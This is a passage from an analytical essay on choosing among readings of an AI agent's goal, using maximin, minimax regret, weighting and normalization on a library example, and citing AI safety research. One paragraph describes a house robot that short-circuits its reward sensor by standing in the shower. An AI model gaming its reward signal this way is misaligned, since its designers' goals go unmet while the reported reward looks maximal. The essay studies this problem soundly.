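In the library, if the three readings are equally probable, averaging over the worst third of cases is the same as maximin, and averaging over all of them is the same as maximizing expected value. The agent would leave the books alone if it averaged over less than the worst half of cases, store them if the fraction were between one half and two thirds, and pulp them if it were larger. Unlike Hurwicz's rule, this rule answers Harsanyi's objection, because the influence of a bad case shrinks to zero as its probability does. But it needs a probability for each reading, which maximin and minimax regret do not.

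## What happens when a reading is added to the list or left off it?

Maximin, minimax regret and robust satisficing all start from a reading list that somebody has already drawn up. Suppose a councillor tells the library agent that the town may have been thinking of the building, a quiet old hall that people would like left undisturbed. Under this new reading, scanning and pulping the books (P) scores 0, scanning and storing them (S) scores 1, and leaving all as it is (L) scores 8. The regrets are now:

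| Option | Copies | Texts | Access | Building | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: scan and pulp | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| S: scan and store | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| L: leave all as it is | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

Minimax regret now chooses leaving the books alone instead of storing them. If the agent may choose at random, the best lottery is no longer a mixture of pulping and storing. It now pulps the books with probability 3/7 and leaves them alone with probability 4/7, and the largest expected regret under the best lottery rises from 2 to 3.43. Maximin already chose leaving the books alone. Robust satisficing with a regret limit of 3 still chooses storing them, which meets that limit under three of the four readings.

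The councillor's reading hardly affects an agent that maximizes expected value. If the agent gives the building reading a probability of 1% and splits the rest evenly among the others, P averages 6.6, S 5.95 and L 4.37, so it pulps the books as before. It would leave them alone only if the building reading had a probability above about 23%. Minimax regret ignores how likely the new reading is. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) notes that regret formulations treat performance in all scenarios as equally important. Anyone who can get a far-fetched reading onto the list therefore has a good deal of power over the choice.

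Adding a reading doesn't always change the choice. A new reading can raise an option's largest regret but can't lower it, so S would have remained the choice if its regret under the new reading had been 3 points or less. A blend of readings already on the list can't change the choice. For example, an even blend of copies and texts scores P at 5, S at 5.5 and L at 4. Their regrets are 0.5, 0 and 1.5, well below the largest regrets in the table.

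Near-duplicates are harmless to maximin and minimax regret for the same reason. Suppose the agent splits the copies reading into one about bindings and one about paper, and both score the three options exactly as copies did. Repeating a column leaves every option's lowest score and largest regret unchanged, so both rules choose as before. If the two columns differ slightly, the lowest scores move by no more than that difference and the largest regrets by no more than twice as much. But an agent that gives every reading equal probability would switch from P to S, because their averages are now 5 and 5.25. It could avoid this by dividing the original reading's one third between the two new ones. Splitting a reading also affects rules that count readings, such as robust satisficing.

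### Leaving a reading off

If the copies reading is left off the original table, P dominates both alternatives, so maximin, minimax regret and expected value all recommend pulping the books, and the agent calculates that its largest regret is zero. Robust satisficing with a regret limit of 3 accepts S as well as P, because the regrets of S are only 2 and 3, but dominance breaks the tie in favor of P. If the town meant the copies, the true regret of pulping the books is 4, and the choice cannot be undone.

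The calculation is correct for the readings on the list. Minimax regret, maximin and robust satisficing guarantee nothing about any other reading. Neither does maximizing expected value, because leaving a reading off the list amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Before the councillor spoke, the agent could have stored the books believing this was within 3 points of the best option, when it was 7 points short under the building reading.

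A superfluous reading is also easier to spot than an omitted one. It makes the agent too cautious and its largest regret high, and the agent can report which reading is responsible, so someone can ask whether it belongs on the list. When a reading is omitted, the largest regret looks smaller than it is, so no one has a reason to check the list.

### Why the list cannot include everything

It might seem safest to list every reading anyone can think of. The trouble is that a long enough list contains readings that cancel each other out. Take any reading r and its exact opposite, −r, which scores every option at minus its score under r. Write max r and min r for the highest and lowest scores that any available option gets under r. Then for any option a,

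Reg(a, r) = max r − r(a)

Reg(a, −r) = r(a) − min r

The second line holds because the best option under −r is the worst one under r. Adding the two lines shows that the regrets sum to max r − min r for every a, so at least one of them is at least half that range.

In the library example, scores on the texts reading range from 4 to 10, so once the agent lists both that reading and its opposite, every option has a largest regret of at least 3. If the agent also adds the opposites of copies and access, the largest regrets are 6 for P, 4 for S and 6 for L. Tossing a fair coin between pulping the books and leaving them alone gives a largest expected regret of 3, and the proof shows that no lottery can do better.

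*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a version of this for agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In one of its examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the signal may distort them in any way. Then for every possible true reward function R, some distortion of its mirror image, 1 − R, produces exactly the same signal, so the robot can never tell the two apart. Whether it stays in the shower or bakes cakes, the reward it observes may be false. A policy that earns k over t steps under one function earns t − k under the other, so every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret any policy could have.

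Armstrong and Mindermann applied this theorem to an agent that learns what people want by watching them. Even if the agent predicts a person's behavior perfectly, it can't tell from that behavior whether the person has a sensible goal or its exact opposite, as with the librarian who might secretly hate books. So the agent needs some other basis for leaving the opposite off its list. Otherwise, the half-range bound applies.

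If the list of readings is unlimited, the worst-case rule may not favor any policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers an agent that watches an expert in one environment and must then act in another. Some reward functions make every policy in the expert's environment equally good, so they are consistent with whatever the expert did. In the new environment, the same functions can make any given policy arbitrarily bad if their values are large enough. The worst-case loss is then infinite for every policy, so all policies tie. The worst-case approach works only if someone first restricts the rewards to a bounded range.

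### Who decides what is plausible?

Everitt and colleagues concluded that designers need to state how the signal relates to the true reward. They suggested assuming that the signal is reliable in certain safe states, such as the laboratory where the designers built the agent, and wrong in at most a fixed number of others. They rejected the assumption that the signal is never off by more than a small amount, because all their examples violate it. Even under the assumptions they adopted, an agent that maximized expected reward while allowing for errors could have almost the largest possible regret.

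The equivalent for the library would be a few outcomes whose ranking nobody disputes. If the town confirms that an intact library is better than a burned one, that rules out the opposites of copies, texts and access. This easy judgment removes the worst of the problem, but it doesn't narrow the list further, because copies, texts and access all rank the intact library higher. The agent still needs help with cases where sensible readings disagree, and people's judgments are less reliable there.

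Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and how rational they are, and that these judgments often agree, so people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They also cite evidence that these assumptions vary. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change the values people report. A town council's list of readings may therefore differ from the list the library's users would draw up, or from the one the council itself would draw up a month later.

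There are several ways to make the choice of list less arbitrary, and some of them depend on probabilities.

### Cutting the list off by probability

One method is to keep only the most likely possibilities. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that does this with world models. The agent assigns each model a probability and updates it as it observes the world. At each step, it lists the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β, which controls the length of the list. It then applies maximin, following the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the listed models.

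The same procedure would work for readings if the agent had probabilities for them. Suppose they are 50% for texts, 30% for access, 15% for copies and 5% for building:

| Share β | Readings kept | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | texts, access | P | P |
| 90% | texts, access, copies | L | S |
| 99% | all four | L | L |

With these probabilities, the maximin agent switches from pulping every book to leaving them all alone when β passes 80%, although nobody's view of the town has changed. An agent that averaged the scores would pulp the books.

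In return, Cohen and Hutter get a guarantee against disasters that nobody has described. Let E be any event that has never happened, and imagine a world model that is identical to the true one until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can change their relative probability. If β is high enough, the false model probably stays on the list, and under it any policy that causes E is worthless from then on. The agent will choose another policy or, if every policy has a worst case of zero, hand the decision to a mentor, such as a person. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to ask.

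The chance that the agent ever causes E without the mentor is at most (1 − β) divided by the false model's starting probability. If that probability is one in a thousand, β has to be 99.999% to guarantee a chance of at most 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest that letting the mentor make all the decisions for a period could raise the starting probabilities. They also assume that the true model is among those the agent considers, and they offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent.

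Their agent sees its reward at every step and can discard models that predict the wrong one. The library agent gets no such signal from the town. But the argument about E carries over quite well. Suppose one reading agrees with all the others about the old library but treats pulping as a catastrophe. Nothing in the library's history can make that reading less plausible relative to the others, so a cautious enough agent will keep it on the list and leave the books alone.

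*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) shows that if the cut-off is below δ times the true theory's starting probability, that theory stays on the list through all the evidence with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if the true reading starts at 10%, a cut-off below 0.5% keeps the risk of losing it to at most 5%. Nobody knows in advance which reading is true, so the designer must set the cut-off for the least likely reading she isn't willing to lose. A cut-off that low will also keep many other unlikely readings.

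Some methods list every reading within a set distance of a best guess. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) minimizes the worst-case regret over all reward functions within a distance δ of one learned from people's judgments. Someone has to choose δ, and a larger δ adds readings that can change the decision. Suppose the learned scores of two answers are 10 and 8. If each score could be wrong by less than 1, the first answer is certainly better. If each could be wrong by up to 3, the first answer could be anywhere from 4 points worse than the second to 8 points better, and giving it with probability 2/3 minimizes the worst-case regret.

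*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* does not rely on a single size. For each distance by which the truth might differ from the prediction, it compares a decision's worst case with the best worst case that a planner who knew the distance could have achieved. The library agent could do something similar with only a ranking of its readings by plausibility. Suppose it ranks texts and access first, then copies, then building. It can plan for the first two, the first three or all four, and the highest worst-case scores it could achieve are 10, 4 and 4. P falls short of these by 0, 4 and 4 points, S by 3, 1 and 3, and L by 6, 0 and 0. S, storing the books, has the smallest maximum shortfall, and adding the building reading no longer changes the choice.

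### Weighting the readings

With a cut-off, a reading is either on the list or off it. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, instead give each hypothesis a weight between 0 and 1, with the most plausible at 1. The agent multiplies each regret by the weight of its hypothesis and chooses the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. When every weight is 1, this is ordinary minimax regret.

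In the library example, suppose the copies, texts and access readings each have weight 1 and the building reading has weight w. The largest weighted regret is 6 for L and the greater of 3 and 7w for S. The agent returns to storing the books when w falls below 6/7, so a modest doubt about the building reading is enough to stop that reading from deciding the choice.

Halpern and Leung illustrate how the weights change with a robot that is delivering 1,000 cupcakes when it falls down some stairs. One cake is broken if the stairs are ten feet high, and ten are broken if they are fifteen feet high. The client will accept one broken cake but not ten:

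| Option | Score if 1 broken | Score if 10 broken | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back for new cakes | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Open the box and check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

The robot starts with both hypotheses at weight 1, so it checks. A passer-by then reports that the first 100 cakes are intact. This report has a probability of 0.9 if one cake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. The robot multiplies each weight by the probability of the report under that hypothesis, then scales the weights so that the larger is 1, which gives the ten-cake hypothesis a weight of about 0.39. The weighted regret of continuing is therefore about 3,900, less than the 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues. As evidence from a stable source accumulates, the rule comes to agree with maximizing expected value.

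An agent that kept both hypotheses at full weight until one became impossible would keep checking even after hearing that the first 990 cakes were intact. Halpern and Leung mention the alternative of removing hypotheses whose relative likelihood falls below a threshold, but object that the threshold is "somewhat arbitrary".

The updating rule is the same as for probabilities, so weighted regret brings back much of the probabilistic method that minimax regret was supposed to avoid. But the weights need not add up to 1, so splitting a reading into duplicates doesn't dilute them, and an agent with no idea which reading is likelier can give every reading weight 1 without claiming that they are equally probable. The agent also uses the weights to shrink regrets before finding the largest, not to compute an average as it would with probabilities.

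With readings of a goal, there may be no evidence that can update the weights. Halpern and Leung note that evidence equally likely under every hypothesis leaves the weights unchanged. The librarians' decades of mending and lending are about equally likely whichever reading the town had in mind, so the agent ends with the weights it started with. And when readings have no common unit, halving a reading's weight has the same effect as halving every score in its column, so choosing the weights is partly choosing the units.

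### Asking people

An agent can shorten the list of readings by asking questions, without assigning probabilities to them, provided the answers are reliable. Regan and Boutilier allow three sources for the set of feasible reward functions: limits that a user or an expert states at the start, answers to questions, and observed behavior.

Answers of this kind can only remove possibilities, so they can't correct a list that left out the right reading. Suppose an expert says that the reward for some action lies between 0 and 10, but the user's true reward is 12. The program asks whether it is at least 5, and the user says yes. She also says yes to 7.5, 8.75 and every later question. The interval shrinks toward 10, the calculated regret falls toward zero, and the program may conclude that it has found the best policy, even though the user's true reward function was never in the set. A run of answers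 that all push toward the same limit is at least a warning sign, and a program could respond by widening the limits.

The library agent wouldn't get even this warning. Without the copies reading, P is best under both remaining readings, so no answer about texts or access could change its choice. If it asks questions only to reduce its regret, it will start pulping without asking the council anything. To find the missing reading, it would have to ask an open question, such as what else the council might have meant by looking after the books, even though it calculates no benefit from asking.

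## How do the scale of each reading and the other options on the table change the choice?

The choice can change even when the list of readings stays the same, because the zero and unit of every column in the library table are arbitrary. A reading ranks gambles as well as outcomes. Under the copies reading, storing the books (3) is exactly as good as a gamble with a 75% chance of leaving them alone (4) and a 25% chance of pulping them (0). That is still true if someone adds the same constant to all three scores or, as in the earlier example, multiplies them by ten. The reading therefore gives whoever writes the table no reason to prefer one zero or unit to another.

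### Moving the zero

Suppose someone adds 5 to every copies score. The lowest scores are now 5 for P (scan and pulp), 7 for S (scan and store) and 4 for L (leave everything as it is), so a maximin agent scans and stores the books instead of leaving them alone. The agent still chooses L if the added amount is less than 1, but it chooses S between 1 and 7, and P above 7. Maximin can therefore recommend any of the three options depending on the amount added, even though that amount makes no difference to someone who cares about copies.

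As before, shifting a column leaves the regrets unchanged. The ranking by expected value is safe too, since every option's average rises equally.

A designer can set the zero deliberately by picking a reference point, an outcome that scores zero under every reading. But this choice alone can determine what maximin recommends. With the zero at L, maximin recommends L, as it did when doing nothing was the default. With the zero at S, pulping scores −3 on copies and leaving the books alone scores −4 on texts, so maximin recommends S. With the zero at P, it recommends P. When no option dominates another, maximin always recommends the reference option.

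Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem with the robot that had to avoid lava. They proved that adding a constant to one of its feature counts doesn't change what the robot infers about the weights. It does change the path the robot then chooses. If every path's lava count goes up by 1, every path's score falls by 10 under a set of weights with −10 on lava and rises by 10 under a set with +10, so the zero moves by a different amount in each column.

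They compared three ways of fixing it:

- The first gives the robot's starting position a score of zero, which makes staying put the default.
- The second gives zero to the average feature counts that a robot following the written reward function would have collected in the training world. An unsure robot then falls back on familiar behavior.
- The third uses a separate baseline for each set of weights, the logarithm of the sum of e^score over all possible paths, and subtracts it from every path's score.

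The third baseline works much like regret, because the largest score dominates a sum of this kind. In the library case, the baseline is 4.33 for copies, 10.13 for texts and 10.05 for access, while the best available scores are 4, 10 and 10. After subtracting the baseline, the lowest scores are −4.33 for P, −3.05 for S and −6.13 for L, so the agent stores the books, as it does under minimax regret.

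In a preliminary test to pick a planning method for the main experiment, the second reference point did best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the training and test maps were so alike. The test maps contained lava, but the robot could usually still find a path resembling those it would have taken in training. The researchers expect the right reference point to depend on the situation. For the library agent, familiar behavior means running the library as it ran before the scanner. That is a sensible fallback while it is still possible, but if the roof were about to come down, none of the agent's options would look much like the old library.

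### Changing the unit

Moving the zero of a reading's scale doesn't affect the minimax regret choice, but changing its units can. If the copies scores are multiplied by k, the regrets on copies become 4k for pulping the books (P), k for storing them (S) and 0 for leaving them alone (L). The regrets on texts and access don't change. The largest regret is then 4k for P unless k is tiny, the greater of k and 3 for S, and 6 for L. The agent therefore pulps the books if k is below 0.75, stores them if k is between 0.75 and 6, and leaves them alone if k is above 6.

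That is a fairly wide range for S. The agent doesn't need an exact exchange rate between the readings, only some reason to believe that a point on copies is worth between three quarters of a point and six points on the other two. A rough judgment may be enough for that, though the range may be narrower in other problems.

Expected value has the same weakness. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, a post on LessWrong, points out that when someone adds up weighted utilities, moving a utility function's zero doesn't affect the choice, but changing its unit can. With equal probabilities, the library agent pulps the books if k is below 1.67, stores them if k is between 1.67 and 6, and leaves them alone if k is above 6.

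Maximin also depends on the unit. Doubling the copies scores gives 0, 6 and 8. The lowest score of S is now 6, while the lowest score of L is its 4 on texts, so the maximin agent switches from L to S. Counting copies for more has moved the agent away from the option that is best for copies, because maximin depends on the reading with the smallest numbers, which is no longer the copies reading.

Robust satisficing with a regret limit of 3 also depends on the unit, since the regret from storing the books exceeds the limit under the copies reading once k is above 3. Setting a separate limit for each reading, in that reading's own units, avoids this, but somebody then has to decide how much regret is tolerable under each.

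### Putting the readings on a common scale

Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty have the same difficulty with moral theories. A person who is unsure which theory is right may want to choose the option with the highest expected score, but the theories don't share a unit. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, shows that a seemingly harmless way of matching the theories can largely determine the choice. Under average utilitarianism, the value of a world is its people's average wellbeing, and under total utilitarianism it is the sum. If we assume that the two theories agree about worlds containing a single person, then in a world of billions the stakes are far larger on the total view than on the average view, so the total view determines almost every choice, even for someone who thinks it unlikely.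 If we assume instead that they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view determines almost every choice.

Their alternative is to make some statistic of the scores equal across theories. The same idea works for regret if we divide each reading's regrets by a unit taken from that reading's own column. The next table gives the largest regret of each option in the library under four such units.

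| Unit for each reading | P | S | L | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (scores as given) | 4 | 3 | 6 | S |
| Gap between best and worst option | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | S |
| Standard deviation of the options' scores | 2.35 | 1.46 | 2.43 | S |
| Best available score | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | S |
| Gap between best option and a random reading's favorite | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3 | P |

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the first of these units for moral theories. It makes the best and worst options equally far apart under every theory. Changing the zero or unit of a column then doesn't affect the choice. In the library example, P and L each come last under some reading, so both have the maximum regret of 1 and the choice is S.

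Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject equal ranges because such ranges favor theories that sort options into two classes. In their example, Sophie has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and she could save her family by lying. If the two ranges are equal, lying is as bad on the first theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the second, so even 1% confidence in the first theory is enough to rule out the lie. Minimax regret would make this worse because it would also ignore how little confidence she has in that theory.

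Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalize the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. They offer two arguments that this gives equally credible theories an equal say. The first is that a theory that scores every option the same cannot affect any choice, so they measure a theory's say by how far its scores are from uniform. With ordinary geometric distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation for a fixed set of options. The second argument uses voting power. It assumes complete uncertainty about how a person's confidence will be spread over the theories, and requires that a tiny increase in confidence in any one theory improve the expected result by the same amount, as that theory measures it. They prove that only equal variance meets this requirement.

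The first argument depends on the choice of distance. If distance is measured as the largest difference between two sets of scores instead of geometrically, the argument leads back to equal ranges, as they acknowledge. Variance also depends on how finely the agent lists the options. Measured by standard deviations, one point on copies is worth 1.47 points on texts in the library. If the agent lists pulping ten times, once for each contractor who could do it, one point on copies is worth only 1.29 points on texts, even though the agent can't do anything new.

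Dividing by the best available score gives regret as a share of what was attainable, which is easy to explain. For example, storing the books forgoes at most 30% of the best score under any reading. These percentages don't depend on the arbitrary unit, but they require a meaningful zero, and the zero here is arbitrary. If 10 is added to the copies scores, pulping forgoes 4 points out of 14, or 29%, so the agent pulps the books instead.

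The last row comes from Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, which compares each reading's best option with a "random dictator" policy. This policy picks a reading at random and does whatever is best under it. In the library, it leaves the books alone one time in three and pulps them two times in three. Armstrong likes this benchmark because the policy never takes an option that every reading rules out, and because listing an option more than once doesn't change the benchmark.

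He also points out that readings that agree with one another get a double boost. Texts and access both favor pulping, so the random dictator already scores well on both and leaves only a small gap to gain. Dividing by that small gap magnifies their regrets, which is why this row recommends P. The scale also removes one of the merits of minimax regret, that listing a reading twice doesn't change the choice. If the agent lists the copies reading twice, the random dictator leaves the books alone half the time, the largest regrets become 2 for P, 1.2 for S and 2 for L, and the choice goes back to S.

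All these units come from the three options in the library. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such methods narrow, and show that every narrow method can recommend choices that go in a circle. Consider three options under three equally probable readings:

| Option | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0 |

With only two options, a narrow method makes the gap between them the same size under every reading, so the option that ranks higher under most readings has the higher average. A ranks above B under two of the three readings, B ranks above C under two, and C ranks above A under two.

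Narrow methods also treat every decision as equally important to every reading. If the library agent were choosing the color of the shelf labels, the copies reading would have as much influence over that choice as it has over pulping. A broad method sets its unit using all the decisions an agent might face, so some decisions can matter more to one reading than to another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favor the broad version but admit that it is much harder to use, because an agent would need to know roughly where an option falls among all the options it might ever have. They aim to describe the correct choice, not a procedure for finding it. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord, develops the argument further in a chapter based on the paper.

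Giving the readings equal say is a substantive assumption. One objection they discuss is that a theory isn't a person, so nobody can treat it unfairly, and if a decision matters little according to a theory, the theory's scale should reflect that. The objection has some force in the library case if the readings are guesses at what one council meant. The council may know how many texts it would give up to save the copies, and then the agent should ask the council instead of equalizing anything. Equal say is easier to defend if the readings belong to different groups of townspeople, since the agent can treat people unfairly.

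### A vault that nobody uses

Now suppose the library has a fourth option. V, a sealed vault, would preserve every copy and let nobody in to read them, scoring 10 on copies, 1 on texts and 0 on access. The best scores are now 10, 10 and 10, and the regrets are:

| Option | Copies | Texts | Access | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: scan and pulp | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| S: scan and store | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
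| L: leave all as it is | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| V: seal in a vault | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Adding the vault changes the minimax regret choice from S to L, even though the agent rejects the vault and the scores of P, S and L stay the same. The vault raises the best available score on copies from 4 to 10, which adds 6 to the regret of all three on copies. This raises the maximum regret of S more than that of L, because the largest regret of L was on texts.

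Halpern and Leung build this dependence into their definition. They define regret relative to a menu, the set of options available, and require the scores on each menu to have an upper limit, because otherwise regret could be infinite. They also note that minimizing expected regret under a single probability distribution ranks options exactly as expected utility does. The menu therefore affects the ranking only when the agent takes the worst case over readings. In the library example with equal probabilities, adding the vault raises every option's expected regret by 2, from 1.33 to 3.33 for P, from 2 to 4 for S and from 3.67 to 5.67 for L, so their order stays the same.

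An added option can have this effect only if it is the sole best under some reading. Otherwise the best score under each reading stays the same, and so does every existing option's regret. The vault would have left the choice at S if it had scored less than 9 on copies. If the agent may choose at random, the vault becomes relevant. One of the best lotteries is a coin toss between sealing the books and pulping them, and its largest expected regret is 5.

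Menu dependence can make an agent's choices go in a circle, as the table of A, B and C shows. Between A and B, choosing A risks a regret of 3 and choosing B a regret of 2, so the agent picks B. For the same reason, it picks C over B and A over C. If it considered only the two options in each swap, someone could charge it a small fee to swap A for B, another to swap B for C and a third to get A back. An agent that planned all the swaps as one policy would see that it would end up with A again, having paid three fees.

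The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that it can be rational for a choice to depend on the menu. A polite guest may decline the last apple in the bowl but take the same apple if there is another. Someone who would accept an invitation to tea may go home if the host also offers cocaine, because the guest has learned something about the host.

Neither of Sen's cases quite fits the vault. Taking L means the same thing whether or not there is a vault, and the vault is no evidence about what the council wanted. But with the vault available, someone who cares about copies could complain that storing the books was 7 points worse than the best available option, rather than 1 point worse. If the purpose of minimax regret is to keep the largest justified complaint small, the vault is relevant whether or not the agent uses it.

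The argument holds only if the vault was a real possibility. If the council could never have paid for it, nobody loses anything by not getting it, and including it lets whoever draws up the options steer the choice, much as including a far-fetched reading would. An agent that uses minimax regret therefore needs to be careful about which options it counts as available, particularly those that are best under one reading and terrible under the rest.

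### What the axioms rule out

One can also ask which rules satisfy conditions that seem reasonable in advance. The mathematician John Milnor took this approach to choices made without probabilities: Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared several rules by the axioms they obey. Five of the conditions that writers in this tradition use bear on the library, stated here for readings:

- Symmetry: the order and the names of the options and readings make no difference.
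- Domination: an option that scores higher under every reading is better.
- Column duplication: listing a reading twice makes no difference.
- Bonus invariance: adding a constant to one reading's scores makes no difference.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how two options compare does not depend on which other options are available.

Each looks harmless, but no rule that puts all the options in a consistent order can satisfy all five. To see why, we can write an option as a list of its scores.

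1. With two readings, (1, 0) and (0, 1) must tie by symmetry.
2. Duplicating the second reading gives a tie between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1).
3. By symmetry, (1, 0, 0) also ties with (0, 1, 0). So (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) tie with each other, because other options don't affect the comparison.
4. Subtracting 1 from the second reading's scores gives a tie between (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so an extra point under one reading is worth nothing.
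5. The same argument works for each reading in turn. Adding the three points one at a time leads from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) through a series of ties, but (1, 1, 1) is better under every reading.

Each of the rules gives up a different condition:

| Rule | Column duplication | Bonus invariance | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, equal probabilities | no | yes | yes |
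| Maximin | yes | no | yes |
| Minimax regret | yes | yes | no |

TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) add that Hurwicz's mixture of the best and worst scores also violates bonus invariance. Someone who objects to minimax regret because its choice depends on which options are available therefore has to accept a choice that depends either on an arbitrary zero point for the scores, as in maximin, or on how finely the readings are divided. Stoye uses the failure of independence to define ambiguity, a chooser's lack of definite probabilities, through the chooser's behavior.

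Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give axioms that single out maximin and minimax regret. For minimax regret, they weaken independence so that it covers only new options that are never the sole best under any reading. Their proof turns minimax regret into maximin by adjusting the columns until the best score is the same in each. In the library, this means adding 6 to the copies scores. The lowest scores are then 6 for P, 7 for S and 4 for L, each equal to 10 minus the option's largest regret. Minimax regret is therefore maximin with the scores under each reading measured from the best available option. Once the vault is available, the best scores are already equal, so the two rules agree on L.

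Puppe and Schlag's main result concerns readings whose scores are always the lowest. Suppose every possible score in a recession is below every possible score in a boom. A firm that uses maximin then considers only the recession. Milnor's axioms are supposed to justify this, but Puppe and Schlag show that here the axioms equally permit ignoring the recession and applying maximin to the boom alone. The symmetry axiom normally rules this out by letting scores swap between columns, but here no score could occur in both. They show that the axioms single out maximin again if the ranges of possible scores share more than one point. The same condition applies to minimax regret, which is surprising because regret uses only differences within a column.

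If the library table contained every score that the readings could give, it would be one of these cases. Copies scores run from 0 to 4, texts from 4 to 10 and access from 5 to 10, so copies overlaps with texts only at 4 and doesn't overlap with access. A maximin agent looks only at copies and chooses L. An agent that ignored copies would choose P, which scores 10 on both of the other readings. The axioms would not favor either agent.

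Puppe and Schlag also describe a case with enough overlap, in which a firm must set a price between 0 and 4 without knowing its rival's price. Its costs are 1 per unit, and its only customer will pay up to 4. If the rival charges 0, no price earns the firm any profit, so maximin ranks the prices 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally. Minimax regret recommends 3, which always earns within half a unit of the most the firm could have earned.

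In all these results, the outcomes already have scores on one scale because a single chooser's preferences rank them all, whether they occur in a recession or a boom. The library has no such ranking across its readings. Whether the copies and texts scores overlap depends on the zero and unit chosen for each column, so the axioms can't justify maximin or minimax regret for the library until somebody chooses a common scale.

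## What is gained by asking only for a good enough result under most readings?

Under maximin and minimax regret, a single reading can decide the choice. Robust satisficing limits that influence because it counts the readings under which an option is good enough. An option that fails under a far-fetched reading loses one from its count, however badly it fails. When the councillor added the building reading, the best option under minimax regret changed from S (scan and store) to L (leave all as it is), but under robust satisficing with a regret limit of 3 it was still S.

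Not everyone who recommends robust satisficing counts the readings under which an option is good enough. Robert Lempert and his colleagues look for low regret across many scenarios. Ben-Haim measures how wrong a best guess can be before an option stops being good enough. Some operations researchers measure how badly a plan misses its target as the guess gets worse.

### Low regret across many scenarios

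Lempert's method, robust decision making, was developed at RAND, an American policy research organization, around 2000. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes how analysts run a computer model many times to build a large collection of possible futures, then compare policies across all of them. Traditional scenario planning used only two or three futures.

In *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) used it to ask whether governments should add subsidies for low-emission energy to a carbon tax. They modeled energy users who choose among technologies and learn from one another how well a new one works. The model had more than 40 parameters, and nobody had good probabilities for the important ones. Robalino and Lempert therefore searched for combinations of values that reproduced the market shares and emissions of 1995 and in which a new technology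 took at least 20 years to grow from 1% to 50% of the market. That limit still allowed faster growth than energy technologies had shown in the past. The search produced 1,611 combinations, with projected emissions over the following century ranging from about 1 to more than 30 billion tons a year.

They then compared three strategies: a tax that starts at $100 per ton of carbon and rises by 5% a year, a subsidy, and both together. They varied the five parameters that mattered most and calculated each strategy's regret, measured in economic output up to 2045. The tax alone did best if users had similar preferences, learned little from one another, and could not expect new technologies to become much cheaper with use. Otherwise the combination did best, and the subsidy alone was never a viable response.

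Robalino and Lempert used probabilities only late in the analysis, to calculate how likely a policymaker would have to consider large social benefits from early adoption before the combination became the better choice. The threshold was odds of about one to two. They then searched roughly 5,000 more points across the full range of parameters for cases that contradicted their conclusion, and found a few kinds, such as worlds in which users learn nothing from one another.

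This procedure maps where each policy does well, and Lempert's group has said that it is meant to clarify trade-offs without determining the best strategy. But Lempert and his colleagues define a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures, using different measures of value. The carbon study covers many futures with one measure of value, economic output, while the library table covers one future with three measures. Lempert's definition applies to both, but choosing from the map is harder in the library case because the regrets have no common unit.

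### How wrong the best guess can be

Ben-Haim's info-gap method replaces the count with a distance. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, sets it beside ordinary optimizing, which takes the option with the highest reward under the best estimate. A robust satisficer names a critical reward c and takes the option with the greatest robustness. For readings of a goal, this is

h(a) = the largest α such that r(a) ≥ c for every reading r within distance α of the best guess

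To apply this to the library, suppose the agent's best guess is that the town cares only about texts, but some share α of the town's concern may really be for copies or access. The example assumes that the three columns share a scale. A shift toward copies does the most damage. It lowers the score of P (scan and pulp) to 10 − 10α and the score of S to 8 − 5α, while L stays at 4. The largest shift that each option can bear depends on the target:

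| Target score | P | S | L | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 80% | 100% | L |
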